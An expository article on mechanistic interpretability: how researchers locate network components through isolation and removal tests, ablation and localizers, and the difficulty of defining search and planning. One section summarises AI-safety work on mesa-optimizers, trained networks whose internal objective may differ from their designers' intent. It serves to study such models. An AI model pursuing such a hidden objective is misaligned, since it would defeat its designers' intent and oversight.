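# Using behavioural tests rather than formal definitions to find functional components in neural networks

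## What it means to find a component by what it can do

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. It can add, translate or finish a sentence grammatically, but training leaves no record of which part does which job. Finding out is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks.

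A component is harder to find when its function has no exact, agreed definition, as is the case for planning and search but not for addition. The online essay *searching for searching for search* describes its own definition of search as too broad to guide anyone looking inside a network. A capability is anything a system can do, such as adding two numbers or predicting the next state of a game. To find the part of a network that has a given capability, researchers can use a behavioural test instead of a definition. The test is a task with inputs, a score and a pass mark. Researchers take the candidate part out of the network, give it the task, and credit it with the capability if it passes. Some parts will have the capability but fail the test, so researchers will miss them.

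### The parts of a network

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation, and it changes with the input while the weights stay the same. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of earlier layers.

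Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream only carries information between layers and does no computation itself.

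Transformers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token to another. For example, a head might carry the information that a subject is plural forward to where the verb must appear. Because each head adds its own output to the stream, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place. An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons and processes each token separately. Even a small model has many of these parts. Pythia-1b, which Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, has 128 heads and about 131,000 MLP neurons across its 16 layers.

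A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out: a set of weights, a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space, or a group of these. A direction is a fixed way of combining the activations of many neurons into one number. Researchers look at directions and groups partly because a single neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, discusses this difficulty.

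Ablation means disabling part of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common methods: setting activations to zero, setting them to their average over many inputs, adding random noise to them, or replacing them with values from a different input. The choice of method affects the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that setting activations to zero often gives noisy results because it can cause disruptions that never occur when the network runs normally. To disable weights, researchers use a mask, a list with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to delete. If f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x, the masked network's output is f(x; m ⊙ θ), where m is the mask and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

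A circuit is a small subgraph of the network (some of its parts and the connections between them) that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates everything else. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches that behaviour.

### Four steps and a toy example

The strategy runs as follows.

1. Name the capability loosely, in ordinary words.
2. Choose a task that shows it.
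3. Disable everything in the network except the candidate component.
4. Credit the candidate with the capability if it succeeds at the task.

Researchers start with a capability and then search for a component that has it. In much interpretability work, they instead divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues call this latter approach reverse engineering and distinguish it from work that "identifies network components for given roles", which includes the four steps.

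A hypothetical network with 1,000 weights receives two numbers and a switch, and returns their sum or their product depending on the switch. A researcher suspects that 300 of the weights, called subset A, do the adding. The task is a few thousand pairs of numbers with the switch on "add", and the pass mark is 95 per cent correct. The table gives the network's output for one pair, 3 and 4.

| What the researcher keeps | Switch on "add" | Switch on "multiply" |
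|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 7 | 12 |
| Subset A only | 7 | 7 |
| Everything except subset A | 12 | 12 |

Subset A on its own adds regardless of the switch setting, and the network without subset A always multiplies. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ran this experiment on real networks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, with less clear-cut results.

The middle row of the table is an isolation test, which runs the component with the rest of the network disabled to check whether the component is sufficient for the task. The bottom row is a removal test, which disables only the component to check whether it is necessary. Step three of the strategy calls for isolation rather than removal.

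Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran both tests on models they trained at OpenAI on Python code. One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry values between them) and 9 connections. Across the tasks in the study, circuits maintained their performance when the researchers froze everything outside them at its average activation, and performance collapsed when the researchers ablated only the circuits. The conditions were favourable because training had forced most of the weights to zero, which made the circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar training loss.

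Isolation scores in ordinary models tend to fall between success and failure, which is why a test needs a pass mark. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that kept 67 chosen attention heads and, at one position in the prompt, replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. On one type of prompt, the model's score fell from 0.55 to 0.27, about half its original value. With a random set of about the same number of heads, none of the score remained. A larger set of 189 heads scored higher alone than the intact model. This set clearly passes a test of whether its heads can do the task, but it is not a faithful copy of the network, because it performs better.

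### When sufficiency and necessity come apart

Suppose training had left a second adder elsewhere in the toy network. Subset A would still pass the isolation test, but removing it would change nothing because the second adder would still produce the sums, so A would be sufficient for addition but not necessary. Suppose instead that both operations received their numbers through the same few weights. Deleting those weights would stop the network from adding, but they can't perform addition on their own, so they are necessary but not sufficient.

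Both situations occur in language models. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit can support the behaviour even if the intact model depends little on it, because other components may compensate when it is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case closer to the shared input weights. In four models, the circuits that could do the task alone were often large and spread out, but ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1.

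Yao and colleagues put numbers on the two properties. Their task is subject-verb agreement: "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is" and not "are". They measure the gap G, the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences, and define

necessity = (G intact − G with the component ablated) / G intact.

A component that makes no difference scores 0, and one whose ablation removes the preference entirely scores 1. To test sufficiency, they run the singular sentence with the component's activations taken from the plural one ("The keys to the cabinet") and measure how far the preference shifts towards "are", as a fraction of the shift caused by changing the noun itself. They use this instead of an isolation test because it is hard to say what "everything else" should include when the component is a single neuron or head. This is a weaker sense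 of "sufficient" than the one in the toy example, since the rest of the network is still running and may produce much of the shift.

### Why a pass counts for more than a failure

A behavioural test can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a component that passes the test without having the capability in the network. If the researcher tested the toy network only on 2 and 2, the multiplying weights would pass as an adder, because the sum and the product are both 4. A false negative is a component that has the capability but fails the test. Suppose subset A worked on numbers that earlier weights had converted into an internal code. It would return nonsense if it were tested on raw digits without those weights, even though it adds correctly in the intact network.

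A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose isolated weights return correct sums for thousands of new pairs of numbers while the rest of the network is disabled. If guessing or memorised answers would not be enough, and the researcher's procedure has not supplied the skill, this one success establishes that the component can do the task. A failure might mean that the component lacks the capability, but it might also mean that the input was in the wrong form, the ablation disrupted the component, or the task was a poor example of the capability. A researcher has to rule out these other explanations before concluding that the capability is absent.

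Removal tests should be interpreted with the same caution, because removing neurons one at a time can miss an influential one. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) silenced each neuron in turn in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing the neuron they label 0 hardly changed the score. Yet cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, and when they averaged over many combinations of removals, neuron 0 was the most influential in the network.

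Researchers who study brain damage have found the same asymmetry. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes Grobstein's conclusion that lesions can prove a circuit "adequate to support a behavior but not that it is necessary", because damage in one place can stop a distant circuit from producing a behaviour it is adequate to support. The rule has exceptions, such as lesions whose effect is the same in everyone and does not change over time.

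### Where the practice comes from

Neuroscientists inferred function from brain damage long before artificial neural networks existed. In the 19th century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific impairments to the location of injuries. In the 20th, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who developed severe amnesia for new events after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. This suggested that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) describe how the field came to treat lesions as evidence of which regions were necessary and brain scans as evidence of which were sufficient. Researchers hoped that combining the two would establish each region's function, but gave up that hope when they realised that different brain systems can produce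 the same behaviour. Neuroscience also supplied the localizer, which uses two contrasting sets of inputs to find the units that respond more to one set than to the other.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, explicitly applied the lesion method to a small network that recognised handwritten digits with about 95 per cent accuracy, deleting its units one at a time. Deleting one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, deleting another lowered it by 1.4, and deleting a third mostly damaged recognition of the digit 1. Deleting two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, which Meyes and colleagues interpreted as a sign of redundancy.

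The use of masks comes from pruning, in which engineers delete weights to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Interest in how many weights could be deleted led to Frankle and Carbin's "lottery ticket" experiments in 2019. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports that subnetworks with 10 to 20 per cent of the original size matched the full network's accuracy in those experiments, but only after training on their own. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used pruning to test what a network already contains. The usual method was to train a small extra classifier on the network's activations, but the classifier may simply learn the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead searched for a subset of the existing weights that could do the task, an approach they called "subtractive".

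Circuit analysis, the third source, turned the strategy into a routine in which researchers choose a task, divide the network into parts, intervene to find the parts that matter, and check how faithfully those parts reproduce the behaviour. No single paper founded the strategy. Csordás and colleagues came close to stating it as a principle when they defined a module by the function its weights perform, where earlier work had grouped neurons by their connections or activity. But the strategy predates their paper and is used well beyond it, and much the same experiment appears in the literature under the names lesion, knockout, ablation and pruning mask.

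## Deciding whether to define the capability or test for it

The choice between a definition and a test matters most for internal search, which has been the hardest capability to define. Roughly, a network searches if it considers several options and picks a good one before producing its output.

### Search as a matter of internal structure

Much of the interest in search comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They called a trained network that fits this definition a mesa-optimizer, and worried that its objective might differ from the one its designers intended. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is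 red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. If researchers could find the search process, they might be able to identify the objective in advance.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Two networks could therefore produce identical outputs even if only one is an optimizer, and no test of the whole network's outputs could tell them apart. The definition also applies to the network as a whole. Hubinger and colleagues warn against reading "mesa-optimizer" as the name of a subsystem, so anyone who looks for a search component is assuming more than the definition requires.

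The definition depends on the word "searching", and people disagree about what that covers. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well, clearly qualifies. So does A*, a route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. Evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks through many small adjustments, are disputed cases. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that even an attention layer might technically qualify, because it scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them.

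### Why looking for candidate solutions can miss search

A researcher might look for search in a chess network by training a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to detect the moves under consideration. This works only if the network represents its options as moves.

People often search by applying one constraint at a time instead of listing complete plans and scoring them. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) gives the example of planning a trip to the grocery store. The shopper's calendar is full, so they start by finding a free hour. They then choose a shop near wherever they will be, and prefer a time just before going home so that the frozen food doesn't melt. Each constraint rules out many plans, most of which the shopper never considers. A probe for complete shopping trips would therefore find nothing until the end of the search.

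A network might also search over compressed concepts. Chess masters remember real positions better than beginners because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network with similar shortcuts could weigh up threats or formations instead of moves, so its options would not match anything the researcher had thought to look for. If the probe fails, the researcher can rule out only search over options in a format the probe can read, not search in general.

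### Too narrow or too broad

A broader definition would cover these cases. The online essay whose author found its definition of search too broad starts from three methods. In "babble and prune", a system generates options at random, scores them and uses the best to guide the next round. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single option. Binary search begins with every option and discards half at each step. To cover all three, the essay defines search as a process that generates initial sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and stops when it has chosen a single action.

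The author called this definition useless. It seems to exclude nothing, since any layered network turns one set of internal values into another until it produces an output.

A broad definition of search gives researchers nothing to check. The alternative is to pick one kind of search, such as tree search, and look only for that, but the network may be using something else. Most networks compute each output in a fixed number of steps, so they cannot run a search of unlimited length and have to approximate it with heuristics, or rules of thumb. The approximation need not resemble any algorithm that people have written down, so a narrow definition can miss the search a network actually does.

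The essay proposed looking instead for the substeps of search, which are each easier to define than search as a whole. These include generating options, eliminating them, scoring them, comparing them without a score, and merging several into fewer. A researcher who found a component that eliminates options could then look for the part of the network that supplies them and the part that uses those that remain.

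One problem with substeps is that they overlap, since merging two options gives the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. The author also expected that finding a substep would be strong evidence of search. This seems too generous, because a chess network that scores only the current position evaluates without searching. Finding several substeps that feed into one another would be more convincing.

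### Giving the process a new goal

johnswentworth describes a property that researchers could test without first settling what search is. On this account, a general-purpose search process takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. What happens in between is left open. To judge whether the process works, one predicts the consequences of the plan and compares them with the goal.

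Such a process is retargetable, meaning it pursues whatever goal it is given. A program that can plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and may do so as a step in planning the longer route. johnswentworth expects training to produce retargetable search partly because large problems often contain smaller ones of the same kind, and one reusable process is more compact than many specialised ones.

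The post contains no experiment, but the property is easy to test. Suppose a network solves mazes and a researcher suspects that one component plans the route. The researcher finds the component's input activations that encode the exit's location, overwrites them with the location of another square, and checks whether the new route leads there. Repeating this with squares that were never exits during training would help distinguish planning from recalling memorised routes.

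An earlier post by the same writer, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a similar intervention for making advanced AI safe: find the system's search process and give it a goal that people have chosen. For that purpose, the process needs to accept new goals, but it hardly matters whether it counts as "search".

A retargeting test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the 2022 post, objected that its definition seems to include fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix. This is a fixed calculation that does not compare options. A commenter on the earlier post gave a possible false negative: Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts specialised for winning. If someone gave it the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those shortcuts and its stored endgame solutions would no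 longer help. It would still be searching, but perhaps so badly that it failed the test. The test would also miss a search process with a goal built into its weights, because there would be no input to overwrite.

johnswentworth replies that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a helpful guide wherever the exit is. A system can derive this heuristic by solving an easier problem in which it ignores the walls. How often a retargeting test would miss real search depends on how far trained networks rely on heuristics of this kind, and the debate offered examples on both sides but no measurements.

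### When there may be no search component to find

Looking for a search component assumes that a network which searches has a distinct part for doing so. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against this. It compares a network to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and, with no time to work through sequences of moves, relies on habits shaped by years of slower analysis. The paper predicts that networks will contain a messy stack of such heuristics, some with search-like features, rather than a clean algorithm that a researcher could isolate.

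Their main reason is that a transformer passes information through each layer once. To repeat a step, it would need a copy of the machinery for that step in several layers, which is a poor use of limited space. They also note that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, is stronger than the best human players even with its tree search switched off. They accept that this does not settle what the network does internally, since it might be simulating moves or using heuristics that approximate the results of simulating them.

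If search is a matter of degree, with no point at which a network begins to do it, an isolation test on any single component would tend to fail, even in a network that does a lot of searching overall.

The essay makes predictions that others can check. The writers predict that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items to pack within a weight limit, will use heuristics and will not rediscover the standard exact methods. They also predict that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although one algorithm could play both.

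A commenter offered as counter-evidence that transformers trained to learn from examples in their input had matched a small network trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, which simple heuristics such as averaging similar examples could not explain. The argument is also weaker for recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and so do not need a new copy for each step. The writers say they would have to rethink the argument if such networks became common.

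### Definitions that researchers can check

Some researchers have written definitions precise enough to use. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions:

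- A simple model m, such as a linear classifier, can predict each future action a from the network's current internal state z and the future situation s, so that a ≈ m(z, s).
- When a researcher modifies z, the network's later actions change as m predicts.

Search requires more than having a plan. The network must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues defined having a plan and searching separately, so they could report that the network has a plan but, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

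*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning in a network of the same design. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions also required an explicit model of the environment. This network has none, so Bush and colleagues required only that it predict consequences in some way.

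They then tested the conditions by training probes to read future moves from the activations, watching how the decoded plans developed and whether the network abandoned bad ones, and editing the plans to see whether its behaviour changed to match. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest of the three, because it rests largely on inspecting examples.

Researchers concluded that a Sokoban-playing network plans, using something like a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which traces how a Sokoban network's weights build plans, also describes the process as bidirectional search. Whether such a network counts as searching depends partly on whether the definition of search requires it to compare values explicitly.

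*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives criteria for a "world model", a loose term for a network's internal picture of whatever produced its data. One of its examples is a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

Let w be the state of the world, which here includes the reviewer's mood. The process α turns w into the network's input by producing the review, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

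g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In the example, g selects the one neuron and φ is a person's judgement of the reviewer's mood. The equation means that reading the neuron gives the same answer as that judgement.

Many uninteresting networks would satisfy this equation, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer. For example, statistics about which words occur together contain rough geographical information, so a map found inside a language model may come from the input rather than the network's computation. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the output. A network trained to label sentiment has to represent sentiment, so finding it there is unsurprising. A "causal" world model must determine some aspect of the output. The sentiment neuron met this condition, because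 the network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed the neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

Li and colleagues look at internals because they don't consider correct outputs enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. But their definition still requires the researcher to decide which functions count as simple. Real networks also rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the researcher must set a pass mark for how close a network has to come.

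### What a definition buys

Definitions help separate groups compare results, for example on how language models write rhymes. A model writing the second line of a couplet might choose the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or choose it beforehand and write towards it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses beforehand. After a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing any of the next line.

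Whether other models do this depends on what counts as planning. Ma and Rui (2026) used two definitions in *Where's the Plan?*. Under the weak one, a probe must be able to read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break much better than from other positions. Under the strict one, replacing those activations with activations from a poem with a different rhyme must change the rhyme the model writes. The largest models in all three families they tested met the weak definition. Only Gemma-3-27B met the strict one, with the replacement changing the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect.

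The weak definition alone would be a poor guide. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They say a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. Qwen-3 14B meets this standard when it writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is", because it already represents "accountant". In couplets, however, even large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead, which fits what Ma and Rui found with their strict definition.

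Definitions also give meaning to claims that a model lacks a capability. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for features (directions in activation space) that point towards a word the model has yet to write. A case counted as planning only if suppressing the feature changed the next word and at least one word in between, and removed the later word from the output. They labelled a case "can't say" if the later word was already in the prompt or the suppression produced nonsense.

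Given the "grab it" line, the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group of features met the criteria. Features pointing to "habit" mattered only at the last word. The definition makes clear exactly what was absent, and also what it would miss. If a model had chosen "habit" early but written a line that suited "rabbit" equally well, suppressing "habit" might leave the words in between unchanged, and this would not count as planning.

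Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the same small model and three others, and split the Claude result into three claims: that an intervention works at only one position in the text, that this position is the line break, and that the model represents the planned word there before it writes the line. Only the first claim held up, and the position was next to the rhyme, not at the line break. In a final test, Jacopin replaced all the models' activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline, in an experiment designed to detect effects as small as 1.4 per cent.

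Jacopin still declines to call this a refutation. The other experiments selected features by the words those features write to the output, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form. The models were also far smaller than Claude.

### Whether internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that evidence about a network's internals cannot settle such matters alone. Belief is one of their cases. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The model might believe the statements, or it might merely accept them, as a person can act on an assumption without believing it. Both states would guide its output, but acceptance changes with the practical stakes while belief responds to evidence. To tell them apart, a researcher has to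 vary the situation and watch what the model does.

Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. As a remedy, they propose what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe testing. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the system would almost certainly fail it if the hypothesis were false. They also want a failure to show that the capability is almost certainly absent, at least in that context. Severity in Mayo's sense doesn't ensure this, because it guards against false positives, and a severe test can still miss many components that have the capability.

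Their argument supports including behaviour in the criterion, but it only partly supports isolation tests. They mean the behaviour of a whole system across many conversations, tools and prompts, and isolating a component removes most of that context. They also concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and that work on internals remains worthwhile.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal mechanisms can provide an objective measure of goals. They argue that behaviour is ambiguous. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same. Even when the mouse heads straight for the cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese or simply food. Internals are no easier to interpret, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed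 behaviour. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system, and they recommend watching behaviour emerge in simulations of several interacting agents.

To support their point about internals, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals from weights, but weaker evidence against reading them from activations, which the classifier was not given. A behavioural test that ran each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned, however the weights were arranged.

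The ambiguity about cheese also applies to capabilities. A component that adds correctly in every trial might be able to add any two numbers, or only numbers below 100. More trials can distinguish between these two possibilities, but no finite set of trials can rule out every alternative.

### Choosing an approach

A definition is worth the effort when the conclusion depends on how the network works. If the worry is that a network might find an extreme, unanticipated plan by searching, it matters whether the network searches at all. A component could pass a behavioural test by returning good moves from a memorised table, without any search. Researchers also need a definition, or at least a precise list of claims, if they want to report that a capability is absent or compare their results with another group's.

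A test is better than a formal definition when every definition is too narrow or too broad to check, success is easy to score, and finding one working component would be useful even if others were missed. A test is also better when many different mechanisms could produce the capability, because any of them can pass the test.

Researchers can often define one part or consequence of a capability but not the whole. Examples are retargetability and the requirement that a planned word influence the words before it. Testing for a partial definition makes the question tractable and still lets researchers learn something from a negative result, provided they state which part the test covers. If the suspected planner in the maze network does not respond to a new exit, the researcher has learned that it does not accept new goals through the overwritten activations, though it may still be searching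 for the old exit.

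## Writing the test

To test for a capability, a researcher must choose a task, inputs, a score, a pass mark and a comparison. These choices were easy for the toy adder because a sum is either right or wrong. They are harder for a capability such as grammar, because no single task represents it and a large part of a language model responds in some way to almost any text.

Two common designs, induction-head scores and localizers, start by measuring how a component responds while the whole network is running. This is weaker evidence than showing that the component can do the task on its own, because a neuron that is active during arithmetic may only reflect a sum that other neurons computed. A more recent design selects components by their effect on the model's output probabilities, then tests them for properties that were not used to select them.

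### Scoring attention heads on random text

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mira Okafor" and later "Mira", the head attends to the word that followed the first "Mira" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without a change to its weights.

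To find these heads, researchers make a block of random tokens, repeat it, and run the model on the result. They then give every head two scores.

The prefix-matching score measures whether the head attends to the right place. At each position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one. Let A(i, j) be the share that goes from position i to position j, and let the block contain L tokens. The token at position i in the second copy also appeared at i − L, so the token to copy is at i − L + 1, and

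prefix-matching score = average of A(i, i − L + 1) over the second copy.

Suppose the model reads "lamp seven moss drum lamp seven moss drum". The second "seven" is at position 6, so an induction head should attend to position 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, which holds "moss". If the head gives the correct positions 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 of its attention across the second copy, its average score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.16 here, and much less with a longer block.

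The copying score measures how strongly the head favours the token it attends to. Researchers take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, use the model's output weights to convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and compare the attended token's score with the others. At the second "seven", the head should favour "moss". Researchers need both scores because some heads attend to the right token but make the model less likely to repeat it, while others copy whatever they attend to, whether or not there is a match.

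Random tokens remove the cues other than repetition that a model could use. In ordinary text, a model can predict "Potter" after "Harry" from memory, or a verb after a plural noun from grammar. In the random block, only the first copy indicates that "moss" follows "seven". However, the test covers only exact repetition, so a head that matches words by meaning might score low. A head with a high score might also mostly do something different in ordinary text.

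The scores also depend on the rest of the network. An induction head typically relies on a head in an earlier layer that records at each token which token came before it. Without that record, the induction head could not detect that "moss" had followed "seven". It would therefore fail a test run on it alone, and a researcher who relied on that test would miss a head that does continue patterns in the full network.

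Later work suggests that induction heads matter less for in-context learning than their scores imply. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads in 12 language models. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Ablations showed that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. A high induction score is still good evidence that a head matches and copies, but it is poor evidence that the head matters much for in-context learning, the broader capability researchers hoped to explain.

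### Localizers for language and grammar

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing scans of people reading sentences with scans of them reading lists of made-up words. Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied the same comparison to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They recorded the activations of each unit (one entry in the list of numbers a layer outputs) and selected the units that best separated sentences from lists of made-up words.

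Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, follow the same procedure. They take each unit's activation at the last token, ignore its sign, and compute Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations under the two conditions, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. The test selects the units with the highest t, usually the top 1 per cent. A small but consistent difference can give a higher t than a large but variable one. With 100 examples of each kind, a unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a variance of 0.04 in each condition, has a t of about 7. A unit that averages 5 on sentences and 3 on non-words, with a variance of 100, has a t of only 1.4.

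AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the selected units to zero, which harmed performance on language tasks more than zeroing the same number of other units. The selected units also predicted recordings from human brains better than random units did. The researchers concluded that the selected units form a language network like the brain's.

Contrasting sentences with lists of non-words is a broad test, because sentences have real words, grammar and meaning, and a unit could be sensitive to any of these. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a narrower contrast, pairing sentences that obey a particular rule of English, such as subject-verb agreement, with sentences that break it. They covered 67 rules and seven models. For each rule, they split the sentence pairs into two halves and selected units separately on each. Between 63 and 95 per cent of the units were the same. When they instead divided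 grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups, the overlap was 1 per cent, about what would be expected by chance.

They also zeroed the top 1 per cent of units for each rule and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs not used to select those units. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 per cent, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. Zeroing the top 0.5 or 5 per cent of units also did more harm than zeroing random ones. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 per cent in Gemma and only 0.76 per cent in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent.

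Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship across rules between how consistently units responded and how much damage ablating them did. The reliability of the units' response to a rule therefore did not indicate how much the model depended on them.

Even the narrower contrast may pick up more than grammar. In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units selected using these pairs had a 13.33 per cent overlap with the agreement units. The overlap between units for different kinds of agreement was not much higher, at 15 to 23 per cent.

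### Whether the ablations show what they seem to

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the language-network results. Zeroing activations can disrupt a model regardless of what the units do, and the risk is greater for outliers, which are units with activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Even storing these values with less precision can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer had selected outliers, zeroing them would damage the model's other abilities as well as its language.

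The objection is stronger against the ablation than against the selection. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, so large values alone would not put it in the selected set. The 1 per cent overlap between arbitrary groups of sentences supports this, because a method that simply picked outliers would have picked the same ones each time. An outlier that responds differently to sentences and non-words could still be selected. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablation with average values instead of zeros, and the selected units again mattered more than random ones.

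Localizers for other capabilities have done worse. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. The localizer for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, which also misrepresents the world but involves no one's beliefs. The other contrasted hard and easy arithmetic.

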